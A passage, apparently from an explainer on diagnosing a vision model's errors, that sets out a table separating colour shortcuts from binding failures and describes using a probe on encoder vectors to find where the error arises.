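|---|---|---|
| Correctly | Cube | Cylinder |
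| Associates red with cubes | Cube | Cube |
| Associates red with cylinders | Cylinder | Cylinder |
| Gives the shape of the other object | Cylinder | Cube |

The last row shows a failure of *binding*, which means connecting each colour with the right object. This failure produces wrong answers in both scenes, while a colour shortcut produces a wrong answer in only one. The test needs many pairs of scenes and all the colours, because a model may associate only some colours with a shape.

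If the model uses a shortcut, the developer can train a probe to classify shape from the encoder's vectors, using scenes in which colour and shape are unrelated. If the probe correctly classifies shapes in new scenes, that would show that the encoder has represented them and that the error arises after the encoder.
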